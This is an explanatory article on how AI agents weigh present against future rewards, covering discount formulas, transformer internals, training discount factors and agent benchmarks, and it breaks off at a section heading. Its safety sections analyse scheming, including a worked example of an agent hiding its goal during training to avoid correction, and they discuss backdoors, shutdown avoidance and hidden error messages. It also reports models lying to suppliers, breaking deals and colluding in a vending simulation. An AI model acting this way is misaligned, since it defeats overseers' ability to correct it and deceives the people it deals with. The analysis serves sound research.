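# How AI systems that plan and act weigh present against future consequences internally

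## What does it mean for an AI system to trade the present against the future?

An intertemporal choice is a choice between options that differ in what they yield and when. Examples include whether to spend or save a salary, and whether to repair a roof this summer or wait until it leaks. Economists have written about such choices since the nineteenth century, and psychologists have measured them in people, pigeons and rats. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now advise people on these choices. They also make such choices themselves when they work as agents that run code, spend budgets and carry out long tasks. A model that recommends paying off a debt before investing has made a tradeoff over time, as has a coding agent that hides an error message instead of repairing the fault.

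Researchers can describe how a system weighs present against future consequences by fitting a formula to its choices or by finding the computation that produces those choices. The formulas came first, and researchers who study the internals of language models have since adopted them.

### Weighing a reward by its delay

The usual starting point is to multiply a reward by a weight that depends on its delay. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) writes the value of an option as V = λ(t) · r, where r is the reward, t is the delay before it arrives and λ(t) is the weight. Given two options, the agent takes the one with the higher V. The paper defines time preference, or "temporal preference", as the degree to which an agent's valuation of an outcome depends on when it occurs. In this formula, λ alone determines that dependence.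 If λ stays at 1 however long the delay, timing makes no difference. If λ drops to almost nothing after a short delay, the agent is myopic and gives little weight to later consequences.

Much of the theory concerns the shape of λ, because the shape bears on whether an agent will stick to its own plans.

Under exponential discounting, a reward A that arrives after D days is worth A · δ^D, with δ a little below 1, so each extra day removes the same proportion of the remaining value. Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that economists adopted it almost at once, although Samuelson himself thought it arbitrary to assume that people behave this way. The model's great attraction is consistency. A ten-day delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whether it starts today or a year from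 now, so an agent that prefers one dated reward to another keeps that preference as the dates approach. This holds only if the agent uses the same discount rate tomorrow as today, as Frederick and colleagues point out in a footnote. An agent that discounts exponentially at one rate on Monday and another on Tuesday can still reverse its plans. A language model may find this condition hard to meet, since rewording a question could be enough to change its rate.

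The hyperbolic form is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of a reward A delayed by D days. The discount rate is k, and a higher k means that delay reduces the reward's value more. A reward delayed by 1/k days is worth half as much as an immediate one. The proportion lost per day is k/(1 + kD), which shrinks as D grows, so the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. An agent with this curve discounts a reward more for a short wait that begins now than for the same wait beginning next year.

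A simpler, related form is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which weights successive periods by 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor β lowers the weight of every future period by the same proportion, and δ discounts exponentially with each period of delay. According to Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007), in *Intertemporal Choice*, give an example with β = ½ and δ = 1, in which a task brings a loss of 4 on the day and a benefit of 6 later. In advance, the agent values the task at ½(−4) + ½(6) = 1 and plans to do it. On the day, the loss counts in full, so the value falls to −4 + ½(6) = −1 and the agent drops the plan. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki note that more general hyperbolic curves fit experimental data better, and that many economic models use the quasi-hyperbolic form because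 it is much easier to analyse.

### A reversal, worked through

An agent choosing between $50 today and $100 in 90 days might discount the later reward at a rate of k = 0.013, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues use as their human benchmark. The rate comes from *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999). In that experiment, Kirby, Petry and Bickel offered 60 people who did not use drugs and 56 people addicted to heroin choices between $11 to $80 immediately and larger sums after a week to six months. Participants had a one-in-six chance of winning a reward they had chosen.

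At k = 0.013, the delayed $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.013 × 90) = 100/2.17, or about $46, so the agent takes the $50. Its indifference point, the delayed amount it would value the same as the $50, is 50 × 2.17, or $108.50.

If both payments are delayed by another 365 days, the $50 is worth 50/5.745, about $8.70, and the $100, now 455 days away, is worth 100/6.915, about $14.50. The agent now prefers the $100, although the payments are still 90 days apart. The preference reverses when the $50 is about 13 days away, so an agent that has planned for most of a year to wait for the $100 will then abandon that plan.

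An exponential discounter can also value the delayed $100 at $46 today. If both payments are pushed back a year, it values the smaller, sooner one at about $2.16 and the $100 at about $1.99. Both values shrink by the same factor, so it still prefers the smaller, sooner payment.

At k = 0.0016, the agent's preference does not reverse. It values the $100 in 90 days at about $87, so it chooses to wait from the start. Rios-Sialer and colleagues got this rate from several language models with a standard questionnaire, but a different way of asking gave them very different figures. The break-even rate for this pair is 1/90, or about 0.011, above which an agent takes the $50 instead of waiting. Researchers estimate k with a questionnaire by asking about many such pairs with different break-even rates and seeing where the answers change.

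The evidence on how well these curves describe people is mixed. Frederick and colleagues give a textbook example of a preference reversal, in which someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but also prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. They also cite a 1981 survey by Richard Thaler, whose respondents gave median answers of $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years when asked how much they would need in place of $15 now. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent, so the rate appears to fall as the delay grows. But Daniel Read later measured discounting over a 24-month period, both as a whole and in three eight-month stretches. He found more total discounting when the period was divided, and no decline from one stretch to the next. If he is right, part of the apparent decline comes from how finely the experimenter divides the time.

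Most of these experiments also don't test whether people change their minds as a date draws near. Subjects answer all the questions in one sitting, so their answers conflict at a single moment. As Frederick and colleagues point out, a later change of mind has to be inferred, and the inference holds only if the discount curve moves forward with the person. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that this moving "now" matters, not the shape of the curve. An agent that measured every delay from one fixed calendar date could discount hyperbolically and never reverse its preferences. Ericson and Laibson likewise treat exponential discounting as sufficient for consistent preferences but not necessary.

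In a test on a language model, the prompt sets what counts as "now". Two prompts that differ only in their delays can reveal conflicting preferences at one moment, but to see a plan break down, the experimenter has to advance the story and ask again. It remains open whether any of the three curves fits these systems. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat the functional form as an empirical question, and in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) most of the models tested lacked even the basic pattern that discounting predicts, a willingness to wait that rises steadily as the reward for waiting grows.

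### When today's action changes tomorrow's options

The examples so far end once the agent has picked a payment, but an agent's actions at work usually change what it can do next. Frederick and colleagues explain that the standard economic model values an offer by the plans it makes possible. A person offered the chance to give up $5,000 today for $10,000 in five years should compare her best plan for her whole future if she accepts with her best plan if she declines. They doubt that people really do this, since it would mean redoing their plans at every decision.

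Economists and computer scientists usually write the problem one step at a time:

value of an action = immediate reward + weight × value of the best continuation from where the action leads

An action's long-term value combines the outcome expected at the next step with the weighted outcomes expected at all later steps. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, the weight on later outcomes is called the discount factor.

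Suppose a coding agent can either patch a bug or rebuild the faulty module. The patch earns 5 points now but leaves messy code behind, so each of the next four steps earns only 2. The rebuild earns nothing now, but each of the next four steps earns 4. The patch has the higher immediate reward, but the rebuild has the higher long-term value without discounting, at 16 points to 13.

When an agent's actions affect its later options, it can also have reasons to remove some of them. Ericson and Laibson describe a person who wants to exercise tomorrow but will nap instead if left free to choose. She may pay to make the nap unavailable if she foresees this, but she will see no point in paying if she wrongly believes she will keep to her plan. Neither attitude applies to a single choice between two sums of money, which is one reason a questionnaire about payments can tell us only a little about how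 an agent will behave over a long task.

### Five explanations for one short-sighted choice

Impatience is only one of the properties that could lead the coding agent to apply the patch, so an observer who calls the agent impatient could be wrong. The table uses the same invented numbers throughout.

| What is at work | A case in which the patch wins | What could bring back the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
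| Discounting | Each later step counts for less than about 0.82 of the one before | Larger or earlier benefits from the rebuild |
| A deadline | Only the present step and the next two count: 9 against 8 | A later deadline |
| Uncertainty about arrival | The project has a 20 per cent chance of ending before each later step: about 9.7 against 9.4 | A guarantee that the project will continue |
| Planning depth | The agent works out consequences only two steps past the present one: 9 against 8 | A task description that spells out the later consequences |
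| Task length | The agent fails at the rebuild half the time and must then work with the messy code: 13 against 12 | Someone else to do the rebuilding |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues define a time horizon as a deadline, the future moment at which outcomes are judged. Discounting lowers the value of an outcome gradually with delay, while a time horizon reduces it to zero after the deadline. One of their tests offers $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. With k = 0.0016 and no deadline, $300,000 in ten years is worth about $44,000 today and the $20,000 about $15,500, so the agent should wait. If the money is needed within two years, only the $20,000 counts, and even an agent with no time preference should take it.

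Uncertainty is harder to separate from time preference because it can produce exactly the same choices. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for wanting utility sooner. Ericson and Laibson explain that a perfectly patient agent will appear to discount exponentially if a promised reward has a constant, known risk of being lost, and hyperbolically if the risk is constant but unknown. For example, if the agent's beliefs about the daily risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward survives D days is 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbolic formula again.

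So an agent that is unsure of the risk can give the same answers about the $50 and the $100 as the impatient one with k = 0.013. Their choices differ only as time passes. After 365 days without a loss, the unsure agent has good reason to think the risk is low. It puts the chance of another 90 days without a loss at about 83 per cent and waits for the $100, while the impatient agent takes the $50. Anyone attributing a time preference to a language model therefore has to state a fixed risk in the question or vary the risk separately from the delay.

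Planning depth is how many steps of consequences a system works out before it acts, and it has no fixed relation to calendar time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues distinguish it from the time horizon for this reason in their survey of earlier research. They note that probes of language models have detected look-ahead over the next pieces of text, which is measured in positions in a sequence rather than in days or years. A model might prepare the end of a sentence while writing its beginning and still give no weight to consequences a year away, or it might answer a question about the year 2050 in a single step.

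Task length is how long a task a system can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known measure of it called "time horizon", which can be confused with the time at which outcomes are judged. METR's measure is of competence. A system that can finish a week of programming unaided could still consider only today's results when it decides what to do. A system could also give sound advice about a pension even if it fails at any task longer than ten minutes.

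### What happens inside a language model

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then processes these lists in a series of rounds called layers, and a typical model has a few dozen of them. At each token position, every layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. This running list is called the residual stream.

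Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: the position that holds "days" can take in the "90" that came before it. In the models that write text, a position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right) then works on each position separately and transforms what has collected there. Both parts add their results to the stream and leave the rest of it in place:

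stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses those scores to select one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to get the next.

When a model is asked to choose between (a) $50 today and (b) $100 in 90 days, its answer depends on whether "a" or "b" has the higher final score. The amounts and delays sit at different positions in the question, so if the model weighs the options, attention has to bring information about them together before the final scores are computed. But the model may simply favour the option that came first, in which case the amounts and delays may play no part in the answer.

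This design has no built-in component for V, λ or k. A discount rate summarises a set of choices, and a researcher can calculate one for any system whose answers are regular enough, whatever produced them. Ericson and Laibson stress that the economic theory is about discounting pleasures and pains, not sums of money. Someone who can freely borrow and lend will trade money over time at the market rate of interest, however impatient she is. A language model in an experiment receives neither the money nor the pleasure. Its k describes a pattern in its answers, and researchers would have to examine the computation to learn whether some part of the residual stream has the same function as λ in the formula.

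An agent is a model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The program sends the model the task and the history so far. The model writes text, which may include a request to run code, search the web or send a message. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The agent may also have a memory, such as a file of notes that it can read and update.

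The model's trained parameters normally stay the same from one call to the next, while the text it receives changes. A plan made at the first call can guide the fortieth only if the agent has written it down or the model can work it out again from the history. Economists who study broken resolutions often picture a person as a series of selves, each making the choices for its own date, and an agent's calls fit that picture rather literally. To be consistent over time, the agent has to make the choice at the fortieth call that it planned at the first, unless something relevant has changed.

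## Why does it matter how an AI agent weighs the future internally?

An agent that gives the future too little weight takes shortcuts that cause problems later. An agent with long-term goals has more reason to hold on to resources, avoid shutdown, or behave well only until people trust it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise write that a myopic system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long periods. Making an agent more patient would help prevent shortcuts but could make the risks from long-term goals worse, so developers can't simply train every system to care more about the future.

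### Shortcuts whose costs arrive later

Suppose a coding agent can save an hour by skipping some tests. Skipping them creates a 10 per cent chance of a failure in six months that would take 30 hours to repair, or an expected 3 hours of repairs. With a discount rate of k = 0.013, the agent counts those 3 hours, 180 days away, as 3/(1 + 0.013 × 180), or 0.9 hours, and skips the tests. With k = 0.0016, it counts them as 2.3 hours and runs the tests. Over a hundred such decisions, the agent with the higher rate saves 100 hours and causes an expected 300 hours of repairs. Its supervisor sees the savings first and may give it more work because of them.

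This argument applies only if the agent foresees the failure and discounts it, and many shortcuts have another cause. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and supervisors rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. Giving more weight to the future would not have helped, because the reward went to the wrong behaviour. Similarly, an agent might hide error messages because its training rewarded clean-looking output, and it would then hide them at any discount rate.

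Rios-Sialer and colleagues worry about coding agents cutting corners, but they write that no agent has yet caused a catastrophe this way. When people can identify the later harm in advance, they can require tests, so an agent's time preference matters more where nobody has written a rule.

### Reasons to wait

Ngo and colleagues are most concerned with "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, on a large scale or in unfamiliar situations. They give several reasons why training might produce such goals. Models often apply what they have learned to tasks they weren't trained on. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. A goal without an end date may be simpler for a network to represent than the same goal with one. Developers may also train systems directly on long tasks, such as scientific research.

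Almost any lasting goal gives an agent reason to survive, gather resources and keep others from changing the goal. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An agent fetching coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, but one with a ten-year goal has a reason to avoid shutdown for all ten years.

If such an agent also knows that it is in training, it has a reason to score well even when its goal conflicts with what its trainers want. High scores make people more likely to deploy the agent and training less likely to alter its goal. Once good behaviour no longer serves that goal, the agent has no reason to continue it.

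Whether an agent hides its own goal during training can depend on its patience, as an example with invented numbers shows. The agent earns 1 point for each step it acts on its goal, but if it does so during training, training removes the goal after that step. If it complies instead, it earns nothing for the ten remaining steps of training and 1 point at every step afterwards. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, complying is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), while acting on the goal at once is worth 1. Complying is therefore worth more when γ is above about 0.835. With 1,000 steps of training left, that threshold rises to about 0.995. Training corrects an agent below the threshold, which shows its goal at once, but an agent above it behaves just as its trainers want until training ends.

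*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. One requirement it discusses is having goals that extend beyond the training episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. It distinguishes schemers from systems that seek reward on the episode for its own sake. Such a system might cheat to raise its score, but it has no reason to hold back to gain something after the episode. Some proposed training methods try to shorten a system's time horizon for this reason.

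There is less evidence for the whole chain than for its parts. Ngo and colleagues call their reasoning "pre-formal" and treat how far existing networks plan towards internal goals as an open question. They cite proofs by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to seek states with many options, but those proofs concern idealised agents with random reward functions. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained models to behave well or badly depending on the date and found that the hidden misbehaviour often survived safety training in the largest models they tested. This result shows that such behaviour can persist, but not whether it would arise without being deliberately trained in.

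Ngo and colleagues argue that if trainers notice power-seeking and penalise it, a system could learn to seek power discreetly, since power often leads to results that trainers reward. Caring about distant outcomes becomes dangerous when an agent's goal conflicts with people's goals, but it isn't dangerous in itself. For example, people would want an agent that manages a pension fund to care about the 2050s. An agent can also value a distant outcome without needing to be the one that brings it about.

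### Why tested answers may not settle it

Two systems can give the same answers to every question in a test and still disagree about a delay the test left out. Suppose one discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.0016 per day, and the other discounts exponentially, reducing the remaining value by 0.1405 per cent for each day of delay. They value a delayed $100 as follows:

| Delay | Hyperbolic system | Exponential system |
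|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $95.42 | $95.87 |
| 90 days | $87.41 | $88.11 |
| 180 days | $77.64 | $77.64 |
| 10 years | $14.62 | $0.59 |

Suppose one AI system discounts future rewards hyperbolically and another discounts them exponentially. A tester asks each to choose between a smaller amount today and $100 after 30, 90 or 180 days. The tester tries every multiple of $5 from $5 to $95 as the smaller amount, and the systems give identical answers to all 57 questions. But when the choice is between $5 today and $100 in ten years, the hyperbolic system waits and the exponential one takes the $5.

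A third system might use the hyperbolic curve but ignore everything more than a year away. It too would give the same answers to the 57 questions, and it would take the $5. To distinguish it from the exponential system, the tester would need another question, such as a choice between 50 cents today and $100 in ten years.

The tester can ask about more delays, which may be enough for a product that handles only a few kinds of decision. Rios-Sialer and colleagues accept that ordinary training after the initial stage may be enough for routine use, but they want stronger guarantees where the stakes are high. An agent on a long task, however, encounters combinations of delay, risk and wording that no tester listed. If researchers could find a one-year cut-off in the system's computation, they could predict its answer about a ten-year delay before anyone relied on that answer.

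Adding questions to a test helps less if a system can recognise that it is being tested. The patient agent in the training example would pass any test it believed was part of training. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been part of its initial training data, and it classified them all correctly. This is some evidence that a model can notice when its circumstances have changed. They did not test whether it could distinguish training from deployment, which a scheming system would need to do.

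### Agents that share a resource

In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) placed language-model agents in a game where taking too much now leaves less for later. Agents collect apples, worth 5 points each, from two regions. At each step, the chance that a region grows a new apple equals the share of its apples that remain. The chance is 80 per cent when four of a possible five are left and 20 per cent when one is left, and an empty region never recovers. The two-player game lasts 50 steps unless both regions run out sooner.

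The agents ran on two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and the researchers instructed all of them to earn as much reward as possible. They also gave some agents statements from a psychological questionnaire about how much people consider the future consequences of their actions. Five of the questionnaire's twelve statements describe a long-term outlook and seven describe a short-term one.

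Over 20 runs, agents without the extra statements stripped the regions early and earned little. Agents with the short-term statements were even greedier. Agents with the long-term statements held back when apples ran low, and either waited or went to check the other region. In groups of nine, the common reward rose as long-term agents replaced self-interested ones.

The long-term outlook worked best when combined with practical advice. Nguyen and colleagues added basic guidance on valid moves, using a long history and avoiding uncoordinated actions. This guidance raised the common reward of the long-term agents by about 31 points with Llama and 44 with Qwen. For agents told only to earn as much as possible, the changes were +8 and −1.

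The researchers also used the model's responses to the two sets of statements to build a steering vector, a direction that they added to the residual stream while the model ran. Increasing its strength made the apples last longer, but the agents did not always earn more as a result. With Llama, above a strength of 0.1, they left apples on the trees that they could safely have taken. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that considering the future and making good strategic decisions are separate abilities.

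In three further games about fishing, pasture and pollution, groups of five agents could talk before acting. Total harvests were 289, 368 and 302 with a vector built from the full questionnaire, but 123, 111 and 108 with one built from a plain sentence about preferring long-term or short-term benefits. So the way researchers define "long-term" when they build the vector greatly changes its effect.

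These experiments show that both a prompt and an internal change can make agents harvest more sparingly, but not that the agents were impatient to begin with. Even a patient agent has a reason to take the last apple if it expects its partner to take it otherwise. The long-term statements also include an instruction to take warnings about distant harm seriously, which comes close to telling the agent how to play. Letting one agent harvest alone would remove the rivalry and make early depletion easier to interpret.

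### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, covers a much longer sequence of decisions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent that runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The agent's score is the average over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten daily payments. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model can hold only about 69,000 tokens of this history at once, so it relies on its notes for anything older.

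In a simulation with results from summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

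In Andon Labs' simulation, the agent that broke pricing agreements most often finished with the most money. Breaking an agreement can look short-sighted because it gives up later cooperation for a quick gain. But the simulation ends after a year, so any loss of trust beyond that date doesn't affect the result, and even a perfectly patient agent could break the same agreements. The final balance also depends on negotiating skill, memory and honesty as well as any weighting of the future. Andon Labs could learn more about that weighting by changing the length of the simulation and seeing whether agents broke fewer agreements when the business had longer to run.

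### How long a task agents can now finish

As people give agents longer tasks, early decisions will more often cause problems later in the same task. METR usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it estimated 12 hours of human work, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

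*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next round of results, published on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Both that figure and the accompanying estimate that task length doubles about every 3.6 months are second-hand.

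METR stresses that it measures task difficulty, not how long an agent acts alone, so its results do not show that an agent can work unaided for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times also come from skilled people new to the project, and someone who already knew it would often need less time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

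Another limitation is that an agent can do well on METR's original tasks without often having to give up something now to avoid a loss later. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between these tasks and real work: very few of the tasks punish mistakes, few require using a limited resource efficiently, and none involves other agents.

Results from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed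 evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Still, several hours is long enough for an agent to build on its poor early choices.

### Whose time preference should an adviser apply?

A model that advises someone on whether to take $50 today or $100 in 90 days will receive neither sum, so there is no reason to base the advice on its own discount rate. Using the person's discount rate can also lead to bad advice about money. Suppose the person can borrow $50 for 90 days at 30 per cent a year. She can have $50 today, repay about $53.70 out of the $100 and keep the remaining $46.30. Even if she is very impatient, she should wait for the $100, provided that she is sure of getting it. If she can't borrow and her rent is due tomorrow, she may need the $50 now even if she is very patient.

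Nobody can borrow against next year's health in the same way, so her own preferences should count for more in decisions about exercise or surgery. But those preferences may depend on when the adviser asks. The person with β = ½ in the earlier example plans to do an unpleasant task and then refuses on the day. The adviser could follow her preference on the day and help her abandon the plan, or follow last week's preference and hold her to it. Her plan deserves some weight because she made it when the unpleasantness was not immediate. But she may have learned something since then, so the adviser would have to ask her.

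Some decisions mainly affect people who are not part of the conversation. Preventing $1 million of flood damage in 50 years is worth about $608,000 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, and about $87,000 at 5 per cent. An official who asks a model whether to build a flood wall has no special authority to choose between those figures on behalf of people who are now children. A model with one fixed rate would make that choice for every town that consulted it, probably without anyone noticing.

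An adviser can often leave the choice open. It can ask about deadlines and debts, give the discount rate at which its answer would change, and evaluate the flood wall at both 1 and 5 per cent. An agent that acts on someone's behalf has to choose, and it may make hundreds of small choices that nobody reviews. Its instructions might specify a rate of 1 per cent while its decisions are consistent with 5 per cent. The official can check one flood wall calculation by hand, but she can't check every order and repair that an agent postpones.

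## Where could a language model's time preference come from?

A language model's time preference could come from any stage of its training, and the prompt can change it each time someone uses the model. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. They then train it on example answers, on ratings of its own answers, and on tasks that a program can score.

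### Copying people, or doing sums

Human writing includes pension advice, economics textbooks and complaints about credit card debt. To predict such text well, a model has to reproduce what both an impatient person and a financial adviser would write. Imitation could therefore give it many time preferences, with the prompt affecting which one appears.

The obvious explanation for a model's choices resembling people's is that it copies them, but it could also have learned the arithmetic such choices involve. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tested this second explanation in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. They trained a small transformer, Arithmetic-GPT, on a million computer-generated equations and no ordinary text. One equation was 0.8\*1+0.8^2\*10=+7.2, which also gives the present value of two delayed rewards under exponential discounting.

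The researchers then wrote the options that people had chosen between in two earlier experiments as sums of this kind. For each sum, they took the model's embedding (the list of numbers in its last layer), and they fitted a regression to predict people's choices from these embeddings. The table shows the percentage of the variation in those choices that each method explained.

| Method | 221 participants | 12,906 participants |
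|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT embeddings, realistic mix of numbers | 67.8 | 95.5 |
| The same, but trained without correct answers | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Embeddings from an untrained copy | 10.8 | 21.1 |
| Hyperbolic formula | 53.4 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA-3-70B embeddings of the questions in words | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B's own answers | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Arithmetic-GPT's training data contained no sentences about money or waiting, yet its embeddings predicted people's choices better than the hyperbolic formula did. Similarity between a model's choices and people's is therefore weak evidence that the model learned its time preference from human opinions.

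The experiment doesn't show that training on arithmetic gave the model a time preference, because Arithmetic-GPT never made a choice. The regression learned from human choices how to use the model's embeddings. It had hundreds of inputs, while the hyperbolic formula has very few adjustable parameters, though Zhu and colleagues corrected for the number of inputs and checked their results with cross-validation. Embeddings can also predict human choices when the model's own answers don't. LLaMA's embeddings predicted up to 98 per cent of the variation, but its answers predicted almost none.

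Zhu and colleagues also examined how Arithmetic-GPT represented the weights 0.99⁰ to 0.99³⁰, and fitted a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.08. This value is within the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that they give for people choosing between small sums. The curve's shape is more interesting than the value of k, because they rescaled the embeddings before fitting the curve. They also treat 0.99 a day as equivalent to 0.85 a year, although 0.99 compounded over 365 days is less than 0.03.

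The human-like curve appeared when values and probabilities were as common in the training equations as they are in daily life, and it was weaker when every number was equally likely. To find out where a larger model's time preference came from, researchers would have to retrain it on different data. They can rarely do this with commercial models, whose developers seldom disclose the training data. Those data might also include the test questions and published human answers, which the model could copy.

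### How a training objective discounts

In reinforcement learning, a training program adds up the rewards that follow an action and makes actions with high totals more likely. A reward t steps away has a weight of γᵗ in this total, where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. When γ is below 1, the weights over an endless future add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ is 0.999.

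With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 per cent of its weight, compared with 37 per cent at γ = 0.999. At the lower value, training would barely penalise a mistake whose harm came 1,000 steps later.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that in reinforcement learning, too, exponential discounting is equivalent to a constant, known risk. Training an agent with γ = 0.99 rewards the same behaviour as training it without discounting in a world where it has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step.

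Nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor, γ, to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A step in this training is usually one token, and many tasks give a single reward at the end, such as a point for a correct answer. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get credit for only 0.004 per cent of that point. Developers choose γ = 1 to avoid favouring short answers over long ones, as *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that even a temporary discount would weaken the final reward that training is meant to use.

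A task that never ends needs a discount factor γ below 1 to keep the total reward finite. A language model's answer always ends, so γ can be 1, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. But the total still includes only rewards up to the end of the episode, so later consequences have no weight unless someone anticipates them when setting the reward.

The episode boundary therefore has the same effect as the deadline in the earlier coding example. With γ = 1, the objective does not discount later rewards within the episode, but training still favours the quick patch if the episode lasts three steps and the rebuild if it lasts five.

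Some researchers do train with a lower γ. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used discounting to shorten the answers of four models while maintaining average accuracy. In further runs with Qwen3 1.7B, smaller values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) compared γ = 0.98 with γ = 1 for Gemma 2. The discounted version scored slightly higher on two sets of maths problems, with 98.8 per cent against 98.5 on one and 88.1 against 87.1 on the other.

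A published value of γ can also mislead readers about whether the final reward was discounted. Some training programs use a γ slightly below 1 to make their estimates of each token's contribution less noisy, but don't discount the final reward.

### Learning a hyperbolic curve

Common reinforcement-learning methods estimate the value of one situation from the value of the next, multiplied by a fixed γ, so they discount exponentially. Fedus and colleagues got a hyperbolic curve from the same methods by using the fact that the average of γᵏᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + kt). Small values of γ make the average drop quickly at first. After a few steps they contribute almost nothing, and the larger values make the rest of the curve fall slowly. An agent can't learn a separate value estimate for every γ, so theirs learned estimates for a limited set of γs and took a weighted sum.

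Researchers tested this in Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths. The first path has 1 step and pays 1 point, the second has 4 steps and pays 2, the third has 9 and pays 3, and so on. The agent learned without any danger, then faced a risk of dying at each step. It could not observe this risk, which varied between episodes. When the agent's k matched the distribution of risks, the mean squared error in its valuations was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ.

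An agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the best path, so its choice alone would not have revealed the error. The error would have mattered for other choices. At the experiment's k of 0.05, a reward of 10 after 100 steps is worth 1.67 points, but this agent would value it at only 0.80.

The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then built a version that learned with many values of the discount factor γ but chose its actions using only one. It did about as well as the hyperbolic agent, so the improvement probably came from learning over several time horizons rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

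These agents had a separate value estimate for each γ, which ordinary language-model training does not produce. If a language model's answers follow a hyperbolic curve, the curve more likely comes from human text or numerical reasoning than from this method.

### Instructions, ratings and the prompt

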